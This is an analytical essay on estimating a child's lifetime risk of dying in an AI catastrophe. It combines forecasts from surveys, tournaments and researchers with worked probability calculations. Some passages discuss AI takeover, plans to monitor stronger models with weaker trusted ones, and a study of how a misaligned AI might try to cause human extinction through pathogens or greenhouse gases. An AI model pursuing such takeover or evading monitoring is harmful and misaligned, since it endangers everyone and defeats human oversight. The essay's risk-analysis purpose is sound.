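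Most published estimates are of the overall risk by a certain date. A well-known recent example is the survey of AI safety leaders mentioned in the previous section. In February, before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the whole range from 5% to 95%.

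The organisers had invited people for their work on existential risk, and few people choose that work if they think the risk is negligible. One critic thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. The question also did not mention AI. One attendee thought the most likely cause was nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction alone at less than 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The 25% is therefore neither a neutral estimate of the danger from AI nor a child's chance of being killed.

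The public forecasts on Metaculus are much lower. According to Growiec and Prettner, in March 2026 they implied about a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. These forecasts may be too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival would not be alive to be penalized. They are also inconsistent across questions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes that the site's busiest question on extinction before 2100 stood at only 0.3%.

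The next table sorts the estimates by whether they already allow for the chance that the AI never arrives.

| Estimate | Event | Includes the chance of arrival? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 5% | Permanent loss of control by 2070 | Yes |
| Carlsmith, 7.9% | The same, if the systems are feasible by 2070 | No |
| Summit attendees, 25% | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | Yes |
| Metaculus, about 3% | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Yes |
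| Tournament experts, 2% | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Yes |
| Tournament experts, 6% | Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | No |
| Metaculus, 2% | Extinction within five years of AGI | No |

The most common error in this kind of calculation is to multiply an estimate marked "yes" by the probability that AGI arrives, which counts the chance of no arrival twice. A parent who multiplied the summit's 25% by LEAP's 80% chance of AGI by 2100 would get 20%, although the attendees had already allowed for the possibility that AGI would not arrive. The error would be much larger over the child's first 18 years, because LEAP gives only a 27% chance that AGI arrives in that period.

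To turn an overall risk into a conditional one, divide by the arrival probability for the same date. If lags are short:

q = R(T) ÷ F(T)

Both numbers in the division should come from the same people. Dividing the summit's 25% by LEAP's 80% gives 31%, but the summit attendees expected AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts did and were probably more confident that it would come. If they gave AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100, their estimate of the conditional risk was about 26% (own arithmetic).

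### Extending Hinton's estimate to 2100

In late 2024, Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years. To find what this implies for a child's lifetime, we can use the midpoint of 15% and, for simplicity, start the 30 years in 2026. They end in 2055, when the child turns 30.

Multiplying 15% by LEAP's 80% gives 12% by 2100. This cannot be right, since the risk over 75 years can't be lower than the risk over the first 30. The correct calculation first finds the conditional risk. LEAP's curve puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2055 at about 47%, so:

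q = 0.15 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 32%

R(2100) = 0.32 × 0.80 ≈ 26%

The answer depends heavily on when Hinton thinks the AI will arrive. The table compares four possibilities, all without a lag (my own arithmetic). The early dates are the invented ones from the previous section, with an 80% chance of arrival by 2100.

| Assumption | Conditional risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2055 is certain | 15% | 15% |
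| Early dates (50% chance of AGI by about 2036) | 23% | 18% |
| LEAP's dates (50% chance of AGI by about 2057) | 32% | 26% |
| The same hazard every year | Not used | 33% |

If transformative AI is certain to arrive within the 30 years, all of the danger falls in that period and the years after 2055 add none. If it may arrive later, part of the danger comes after 2055, and the AI must also be more dangerous to produce a 15% risk in the shorter time before 2055 ends. A constant hazard gives the highest figure because it assumes that every year from 2056 to 2100 is as dangerous as every year before. That assumption makes sense only for someone who thinks the danger will continue long after the AI arrives.

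For someone who expects superintelligence soon, Hinton's 15% is close to a lifetime figure, but someone who expects it around the middle of the century would need to adjust it upwards. The estimate also depends on which of his statements one uses, since Growiec and Prettner list him at about 50%.

### When the conditional risk is itself uncertain

Few people who estimate a conditional risk of 10% are sure of it. They may think alignment could be easy, with a risk near zero, or extremely hard, with a risk above 50%. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that most forecasters handle this uncertainty badly, and that the best estimate of the risk from an out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%.

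It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and asked for the probabilities of steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI had arrived. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. A simulation then calculated the risk in 5,000 imaginary worlds. For each world, it picked a respondent at random for each question and multiplied the answers. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

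This is because later steps in a chain cannot make up for a low probability at an earlier one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%. Adding a final step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%, because no probability can exceed 100%. When people disagree widely about every step, most random combinations of their answers include at least one low probability.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results. A geometric mean is calculated by multiplying results together instead of adding them, so very small numbers strongly affect it. If one world had a risk of exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, however dangerous the other 4,999 were. The author had changed answers of 0% to 1%, partly for technical reasons. Because the simulation drew each answer independently, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of its results must be close to the original 18.7%.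 The essay acknowledges that this average is much higher than 1.6%.

For a person's overall risk, the arithmetic mean is the right one, as in the earlier example of three equally likely conditional risks. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, or easy, with a 0.1% risk. Picture 2,000 equally likely futures, 1,000 of each kind. Catastrophe happens in 300 of the hard ones and 1 of the easy ones:

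(300 + 1) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 15%

The geometric mean of 30% and 0.1% is 1.7%, or only 34 of 2,000 futures. A parent who used it would leave out nearly 270 futures in which a catastrophe happens.

The essay borrows its method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why people see no alien civilisations. The average is misleading in that case because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is how likely it is that there are any. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would be no surprise. In the case of AI, the quantity being averaged is already the probability of catastrophe.

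The choice of average changes the overall risk more than tenfold. If transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, a conditional risk of 18.7% gives an overall risk of 15%, and a conditional risk of 1.6% gives 1.3% (own arithmetic). The previous section described a case for using the geometric average of odds when several forecasters have different information, but that method combines different people's opinions and does not apply to the possibilities that one person is weighing.

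The simulation also combines answers from different people, which breaks the link between related answers. Someone who thinks alignment is hard, for example, probably also thinks a misaligned AI would be hard to contain. When the 42 respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2%, somewhat higher than the product.

Still, the essay usefully shows how much new evidence could change the estimate. If half of the possible worlds have an average risk of 1%, the other half must average about 36% to give 18.7% overall (own arithmetic). A parent's estimate could one day fall to almost nothing if evidence shows that alignment is easy, or double if it shows that alignment is hard. The author therefore recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world this is, and thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain a misaligned AI.

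### How accurate the forecasters have been

The 2022 tournament is the most careful attempt so far to get good forecasts of the danger. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Between June and October they gave these medians for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
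| The same: domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These are overall risks, so they already account for whether transformative AI arrives. The tournament counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. If the experts' medians are treated as one person's beliefs, their 12% risk consists of a 3% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of a disaster short of extinction. The child's chance of dying in such an event would then be between about 4% and 12%, depending on how many people die in the disasters short of extinction (own arithmetic).

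Months of argument changed few minds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on 38 of them and finds that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

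This is good evidence that the tournament's arrival dates were too late, but weaker evidence about the conditional risk. The follow-up survey helps to separate the two. If AGI by 2070 were certain, the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 would rise from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%. Correcting the dates would therefore multiply the superforecasters' estimate by more than four but still leave it far below the experts', because the two groups also disagree about how dangerous AGI would be.

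A parent also can't use accuracy on the short-term questions to decide whose estimate of the long-run risk to trust. The two groups were about equally accurate on the full set of 38, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimate of that risk. Individual forecasters did worse on average than a rule that extended current trends.

The experts may not represent their fields either. In the discussion below Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI. The format of a question can also change the answers greatly. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risks were about a million times lower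 when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody in the discussion knew how much smaller.

### Forecasts or prophecies

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks people should not treat such numbers as forecasts. He considers them "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

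In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes his team's research into whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could succeed. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible. They found that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if the AI could get them made without anyone stopping it.

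This is a reason to lower estimates of extinction, but a much weaker reason to lower estimates of a child's chance of dying. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That would not count as extinction, but any particular child would almost certainly die. His study also does not cover how likely an AI is to try to cause extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. By a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. If the true risk from AI were one in a million, a forecaster who said 1% could have an excellent record and still be too high by a factor of 10,000. They also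 suspect that a disproportionate share of AI researchers and forecasters were worried about AI to begin with.

The usual reply is that decisions can't wait for a better method. Carlsmith is sympathetic to doubts about long-range forecasting, but points out that people's actions express bets about the future even when they refuse to state a probability. Vermeer, for example, opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That position is sensible if the risk is 0.1% but much harder to defend if it is 30%, so it depends on a rough estimate of the risk.

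Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments using these numbers to justify restrictions on people who reasonably disagree. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, a group that includes parents. Many of a parent's decisions don't depend on the precise value of q. With LEAP's dates, a conditional risk of 1% gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe before the child turns 18, and a conditional risk of 32% gives about 9% (own arithmetic). The child will very probably grow up in either case, so it makes sense to save for university. But a parent deciding whether to vote for a pause in AI development, which would slow medical progress somewhat, has good reason to care which estimate is closer to the truth.

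## When earlier arrival means higher risk

So far, moving the arrival dates earlier has hardly changed the child's lifetime risk, because every arrival carried the same conditional risk. Many people who worry about AI would disagree. They think a transformative AI that arrived in 2030 would be more dangerous than one that arrived in 2070. To allow for this, the calculation needs q(a), the conditional risk that varies with the arrival year. If there is no lag, the full sum over arrival years becomes:

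R(2100) = F(2100) × q̄

Here q̄ is the weighted average of q(a) over the arrival dates up to 2100. If q(a) falls over time, earlier arrival dates raise q̄ and therefore the lifetime risk, even when F(2100) stays the same.

### A risk that falls every year

McAleese proposed a simple version of q(a) in August 2022. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 50% if superintelligence had arrived that year, and assumed that alignment research would lower it by one percentage point a year. To combine this with LEAP's forecast, the calculation below treats AGI and superintelligence as the same milestone and splits the 80% chance of arrival by 2100 into four chances of 20%. The dates are roughly the middle of each quarter of LEAP's curve (own arithmetic).

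| Arrival | Child's age | Chance | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 8 | 20% | 39% | 7.8% |
| 2045 | 20 | 20% | 27% | 5.4% |
| 2057 | 32 | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| 2080 | 55 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Not by 2100 | | 20% | | 0% |

The total is about 16%, which is 80% times an average conditional risk of about 20%. The straight line gives −8% for 2080, but a probability can't be negative, so the table uses zero. Almost half of the total comes from arrival in 2033, compared with only a quarter if the conditional risk were constant.

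If every date moves five years earlier, to 2028, 2040, 2052 and 2075, the conditional risks become 44%, 32%, 20% and 0%, and the total rises to about 19%. Moving the first three dates adds one percentage point each to the total, while moving the last adds nothing because McAleese's line reaches zero in 2072.

Four dates are enough to estimate the lifetime total, because spreading each 20% evenly over its quarter of the curve also gives 16%. But they understate the risk by age 18, giving 7.8% compared with about 10% for the even spread.

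### How much depends on the guesses

McAleese acknowledges that his starting value and slope are both guesses. He thought the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment. He also used Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the century, which assumes that people will make a serious effort to reduce the danger. Since researchers had made some effort by 2022, but not much, he chose a starting value between the two. The slope amounts to guessing that alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

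He expected the pace of research to vary. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which should slow progress, but their numbers are growing. Their work should also become more useful as the date approaches, because they can experiment on systems more like the ones that matter. He guessed that these effects would combine to make progress roughly linear.

Bostrom instead assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, so it never reaches zero. The following table shows my own calculations for both assumptions with each of the four arrival dates.

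| Risk in 2022 | Fall each year | Risk by 2100 | With every date five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 50% | Half a point | 27.3% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 1 point | 16.2% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 2 points | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| 25% | 1 point | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 1 point | 46.6% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 2% of its value | 22.3% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 10% of its value | 4.3% | 7.3% |

The lifetime risk ranges from 3% to 47% depending on the guesses, whereas arrival five years earlier adds at most four percentage points. The relative increase is still large if safety is improving quickly. If the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, arrival five years earlier raises the lifetime total by about 70%, whatever the original dates were.

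McAleese wanted to compare AI with dangers hundreds of times smaller, so he thought an answer within a factor of ten was good enough. A parent needs more precision, since a factor of ten is the difference between 16% and 1.6%.

### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

More recent evidence comes from LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists forecast how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity in the space of five years. They answered once for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030 and once for a world of rapid progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median experts' answers:

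| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can review scientific literature as well as a good PhD student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. A moderate scenario lies between the two. All three describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people can, not how widely people use it.

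The percentages are cumulative. The 10% by 2100 includes the 5% by 2050, which includes the 1% by 2030, so adding them would count the risk before 2030 three times. The estimates also account for how AI might develop after 2030. Multiplying the 2% by an arrival probability would be a mistake, because the experts had already considered that, after a slow start, AGI might arrive in 2060 or never.

The forecasts are less clear about q(a), because the scenarios specify how capable AI is in 2030, not when transformative AI arrives. The rapid scenario roughly corresponds to arrival by 2030, so 10% is a rough value of q for very early arrival. The 2% for the slow scenario combines the chance of later arrival with the risk if it happens. If AGI still had an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 after a slow start, the conditional risk would be 2.5%, a quarter of the risk for early arrival. If the chance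 were only 20%, the conditional risk would be 10%, and later arrival would be no safer (own arithmetic). The true figure is probably closer to 2.5%, because the same panel's median forecast for AGI by 2100 was 80% overall, with most of that probability after 2039.

Much of the danger in the rapid scenario comes long after 2030. The forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.21% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.11% from 2051 to 2100 (own arithmetic). This looks more like a state risk than a transition risk, so earlier arrival would be worse for a child partly because the child would be exposed for more years.

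Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress and that panelists could not choose stagnation. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the survey, replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some of them thought AI had already reached that level. If the experts pictured the slow scenario as written, the risk in a world where AI stalled might be lower than the 2% estimate.

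Bouchard also pointed out that the experts' forecasts for the scenarios are predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best and 28% to choose the slow one. An expert could be 99% sure that a scenario would get 23% of the vote. If we use these shares as probabilities anyway, and the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between about 4% and 8% (own arithmetic).

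### Beliefs about dates and beliefs about danger

The forecasts above describe what one person would expect in different circumstances, while the following figures compare different people's views. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk. The correlation between a person's median date for AGI and their estimate of existential risk was r = −0.25, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. On average, someone whose date was one standard deviation earlier than the mean put the risk about six percentage points higher (own arithmetic).

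This correlation is weak evidence even about the people surveyed. With 59 respondents, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero (own calculation). It also does not directly measure q(a). The correlation could appear even if every respondent thought the arrival date made no difference to the danger. For example, people who find AI impressive might expect it sooner and also fear it more.

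A correlation between people does matter when combining their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 100% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 30% conditional risk, while another gives 50% and 2%. There are two ways to average them:

Average the inputs first: 75% × 16% = 12%

Average the products: (30% + 1%) ÷ 2 = 15.5%

If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, 15.5% is the correct probability. Averaging the inputs first gives a lower figure because it ignores that the forecaster who is more confident AGI will arrive also thinks it more dangerous. Averaging the inputs can also overestimate the risk. If the conditional risks were swapped, it would still give 12%, but the products would be 2% and 15%, which average 8.5%.

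The pooled risk, conditional on AGI arriving, is 15.5% ÷ 75%, or about 21%, not 16%. If AGI arrives, the forecaster who was certain it would deserves twice the weight of the one who gave it even odds, because the first assigned twice the probability to what happened.

Pooling can produce a q(a) that no member of the group believes. Suppose the more worried forecaster expects AGI before 2040, and the other expects it after 2040 if at all. The pooled forecast then gives a 30% risk if AGI arrives before 2040 and a 2% risk if it arrives later. Yet neither forecaster thinks that waiting makes AGI safer, so neither would expect a treaty that delayed it by 20 years to reduce the conditional risk. News that AGI was coming early should still worry a parent who trusted both forecasters equally.

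The same thing can happen within one person's beliefs. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that if AI is hard to improve, it will both arrive later and advance more slowly once it can do its own research. Later arrival would then go with lower risk partly because both result from that difficulty. A delay imposed from outside would not make AI harder to improve, so it would reduce risk by less than the slope of q(a) suggests. McAleese's slope differs because it comes entirely from the work people do in the extra years.

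### Why extra time might help

The simplest argument that earlier arrival is more dangerous is that it gives researchers less time to learn how to make AI safe. Forethought compares the full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and thinks the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower for the later dates. Those dates allow 8 or 18 more years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, perhaps with AI's help. They also give the AI safety field more time to grow. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times its 2027 size by 2035 (own arithmetic), though Forethought warns that it might die out instead.

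The risk depends on how fast AI advances as well as when it arrives. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor and test stronger ones. This may work if each new model is only slightly better than the last, but a sudden jump could leave the trusted models too far behind. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published a plan to slow the development of superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting that development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Slowing this last stage could lower the risk even if human-level AI arrived no later.

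Governments and the public also need time to adapt. In LEAP's ninth wave, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous for this reason. Some of them expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and 50% by 2035, which implies overall chances of about 16% and 31% (own arithmetic). An AI that transformed the world in 2030 would therefore probably arrive before any warning of that size, and before many of the rules it might prompt.

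The usual reply is that waiting reduces risk more in some years than in others. Bostrom expects only moderate progress on safety until AGI exists, because researchers cannot study the system itself before then. Once they can, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown as they run out of tractable problems. Suppose research cuts the remaining risk by 5% each year before AGI, and by half in the first year of work on the finished system. A one-year pause before release would then reduce risk as much as delaying AGI by about 13 years (own arithmetic with invented rates). Under these assumptions, AGI in 2030 followed by a careful one-year pause could be as safe as AGI in 2043 with no pause.

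But a developer has to be able to pause, and Bostrom notes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months long. Without a longer lead or an agreement, developers would have to release their systems before much of the rapid safety progress had happened, and earlier arrival would mean less preparation.

### Spare computing power

One argument that earlier arrival lowers risk is that it leaves less time for a hardware overhang to build up. A hardware overhang exists when far more cheap computing power is available than AI developers have needed so far. Suppose a company discovers how to automate AI research and can afford to run 10,000 copies of the resulting system. If it made the same discovery ten years later, after the price of computing had fallen by 99%, the same budget would run a million copies from the first day. Progress could then be much more sudden,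 leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes.

A pause could also create an overhang. Bostrom describes a scenario in which companies stop training new AI systems but chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, AI advances explosively, and society has had no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until a dangerous model can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can control it.

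McAleese also considers an overhang undesirable, mainly because cheap computing would let more organisations build superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford a safety team. However, he points out that slowing hardware progress as well would delay superintelligence without creating an overhang. Governments may find chips easier to restrict than ideas, but he thinks hardware progress would be hard to slow because manufacturers have strong incentives to continue.

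The argument also depends on what limits the speed of AI progress. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the largest overhang is in software, in the form of efficiency improvements that nobody has made yet, and that AI would use up this overhang fastest. In the model, investing more now does not change the top speed if investment would reach its maximum before the rapid phase anyway. But if AI is coming soon and investment is still growing, investing more makes the rapid phase significantly faster. Spending heavily to bring AI forward would then cause the sudden jump that, according to the overhang argument, it should prevent.

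Forethought also expects early arrival to bring a faster transition. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, the acceleration would probably come mostly from better software, which AI can improve quickly. If full automation comes later, the acceleration may depend more on building chips and factories, which takes longer.

### Rivals, methods and other dangers

Early arrival could also be safer because fewer organisations would be competing. Forethought thinks that if transformative AI arrived in 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely develop it, whereas by 2045 China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. A few companies in one country should find it easier to agree on precautions than many in several countries. But this may not help much, because even a few companies can race when leads are as short as Bostrom describes.

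Current AI systems learn first from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value and may make it easier to train them to act accordingly. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games would probably be harder to align. The later superintelligence arrives, the more likely developers are to have switched to another method. Forethought finds this the most convincing argument for early arrival. But a new method could also turn out to be safer, and Forethought still concludes that the risk of takeover is probably lower on longer timelines.

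Finally, a long wait leaves people exposed to other dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change at only about 0.003% a year. He is more worried about future technologies such as engineered pathogens, which he gives a combined risk of about 8% this century. A safe superintelligence that arrived before these technologies might protect people from them.

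Two Forethought researchers estimated how this danger depends on when AI research is fully automated, leaving out AI takeover and seizures of power by a handful of people. One put the chance of another major catastrophe over the next century or so at 3% if full automation comes by 2027 and 5% if it comes by 2045. The other gave 1.5% and 4.5%. On these estimates, each year of delay adds about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of other risk (own arithmetic), much less than the one point that McAleese thought a year of alignment research would remove.

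The LEAP experts do not seem to expect early AI to make other catastrophes much less likely. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. AI accounts for 10 points of that, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the slow scenario, they attributed roughly 30% of the total to AI. If that share corresponds to the 2% forecast, everything else again comes to about 5% (own arithmetic). Subtracting medians is a crude method, so this comparison is only rough.

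Whether later arrival is safer overall therefore depends on how quickly the risk from AI falls. With McAleese's figures and the four dates used above, a five-year delay reduces the AI risk through 2100 by 3 percentage points. If each year of delay adds 0.15 points of other risk, the same delay adds about 0.6 points in the futures where AI arrives by 2100, so delay is clearly better for the child on these numbers. But if the AI risk had started at 10% in 2022 and fallen by only 0.2 points a year, a five-year delay would reduce it by 0.6 points, and the two effects would cancel out (own arithmetic).

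## What society is assumed to do

Every forecast of AI risk assumes something about what governments, companies and the public will do, though many forecasters never state their assumptions. McAleese's estimate that the risk falls by a point a year, for example, assumes that people keep working on alignment. A treaty that postpones transformative AI lowers the arrival probability, F, and better testing lowers the conditional risk, q. If F and q come from different forecasters, they may rest on different assumptions about what society will do.

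### Mismatched assumptions

The AI Futures Project clarified in August 2026 that its dates assume AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had assumed no such slowdowns.

Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century, in *The Precipice* (2020), assumes that people will make substantial efforts to reduce the danger. He says his estimates would have been much higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove in time. The comparison covers all existential risks together. If the same halving applied to AI alone, his estimate without those efforts would be about 20% (own arithmetic).

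Other forecasts in the preceding sections make different assumptions again.

| Forecast | Assumed response |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's dates | Nobody deliberately slows development |
| LEAP's dates for AGI | Whatever each panelist expects people to do |
| Christiano's warning about losing control | People build superintelligence without more robust alignment |
| McAleese's falling risk | Alignment research makes roughly steady progress |
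| Ord's 10% | People make serious efforts to reduce the risk |

Ord started from roughly a one-in-two chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within a century. Dividing his 10% by this gives a conditional risk of about 20%. A parent might multiply that by a 95% chance of arrival by 2100, taken from a forecast that assumes no slowdown, and get 19%. But this describes an odd future in which people work hard to make AI safe and never delay it. If their efforts include slowing AI down, 95% is too high, and if nobody makes such efforts, 20% is probably too low, so the parent can't tell whether 19% is an overestimate or an underestimate.

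The size of the error is easier to see when one forecaster supplies all the numbers. Here is an invented example:

| Response | Chance | Arrival by 2100 | Conditional risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Serious | 50% | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The overall risk is the average of 19% and 3%, which is 11%. Multiplying the arrival probability from the first row (95%) by the conditional risk from the second (5%) gives 4.75%, less than half the correct answer. The forecaster's average conditional risk, given that AI arrives, is 11% ÷ 77.5%, or about 14%. Multiplying this by 95% gives 13.5%, which is too high because it ignores the chance that a response prevents arrival.

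### Adding up the possible responses

To avoid the mismatch, list the possible responses so that they don't overlap and nothing is left out. Give each response, s, its own probability, arrival distribution and conditional risk. With no lag, the cumulative risk is:

R(T) = the sum, over every response s, of P(s) × F_s(T) × q_s

The invented arrival forecast used in earlier sections can serve as the case with no response. It gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and the conditional risk is 10%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance of an international agreement that delays every arrival date by ten years and halves the conditional risk. Under the agreement, AI arrives by 2100 only if it would otherwise have arrived by 2090, which has a 74% chance:

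No response: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8.0%

Agreement: 0.74 × 0.05 = 3.7%

Overall: 0.70 × 8.0% + 0.30 × 3.7% ≈ 6.7%

Most of the reduction in lifetime risk comes from making AI safer. The risk would be 7.4% if the agreement only delayed AI and 4% if it only halved the conditional risk. Before the child turns 18, the two effects matter about equally. The risk by the end of 2043 is 4.8% with no response, about 2.8% with the delay alone, 2.4% with the halving alone and 1.4% with both (own arithmetic).

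A parent deciding how to vote needs the separate figures as well as the total. In this example, the agreement lowers the child's lifetime risk by 4.3 percentage points, so a campaign that raised the probability of an agreement from 30% to 40% would lower that risk by about 0.4 points.

The first line of the calculation needs a forecast that assumes no response from society. LEAP's dates would be unsuitable because its panelists have presumably already allowed for some chance of a slowdown. Adding a separate 30% chance of an agreement would count part of that slowdown twice.

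### A ban as one of four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats a ban as one of four ways humanity might survive. The first is a technical plateau, where scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The second is a cultural plateau, where people ban the research that would make it that powerful. If both fail, humanity may still survive through alignment, because the AI's goals don't lead it to destroy people, or through oversight, because people can detect and disable dangerous systems.

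Catastrophe requires all four to fail. Let s₁ to s₄ be the chances of success, in that order, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The risk is:

R = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

The first two factors multiply to give the arrival probability and the last two give the conditional risk. Cappelen and his co-authors calculate the result for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
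|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

With no chance of a ban, the believer in alignment would put the risk at 27%, and the believer in a ban would put it at 68% (own arithmetic). A 30% chance of a ban removes 30% of the risk that would otherwise remain, however large that risk is.

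This is a special case of the weighted sum, in which a successful response eliminates the danger and a failed one does nothing. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of a complete ban would lower the 8% risk to 5.6%, whereas the milder agreement lowered it only to 6.7%. The product also has no separate factor for a ban that collapses after 20 years but gives researchers time to make AI safer. Anyone who expects such a ban has to include its benefit in the chances that alignment and oversight succeed.

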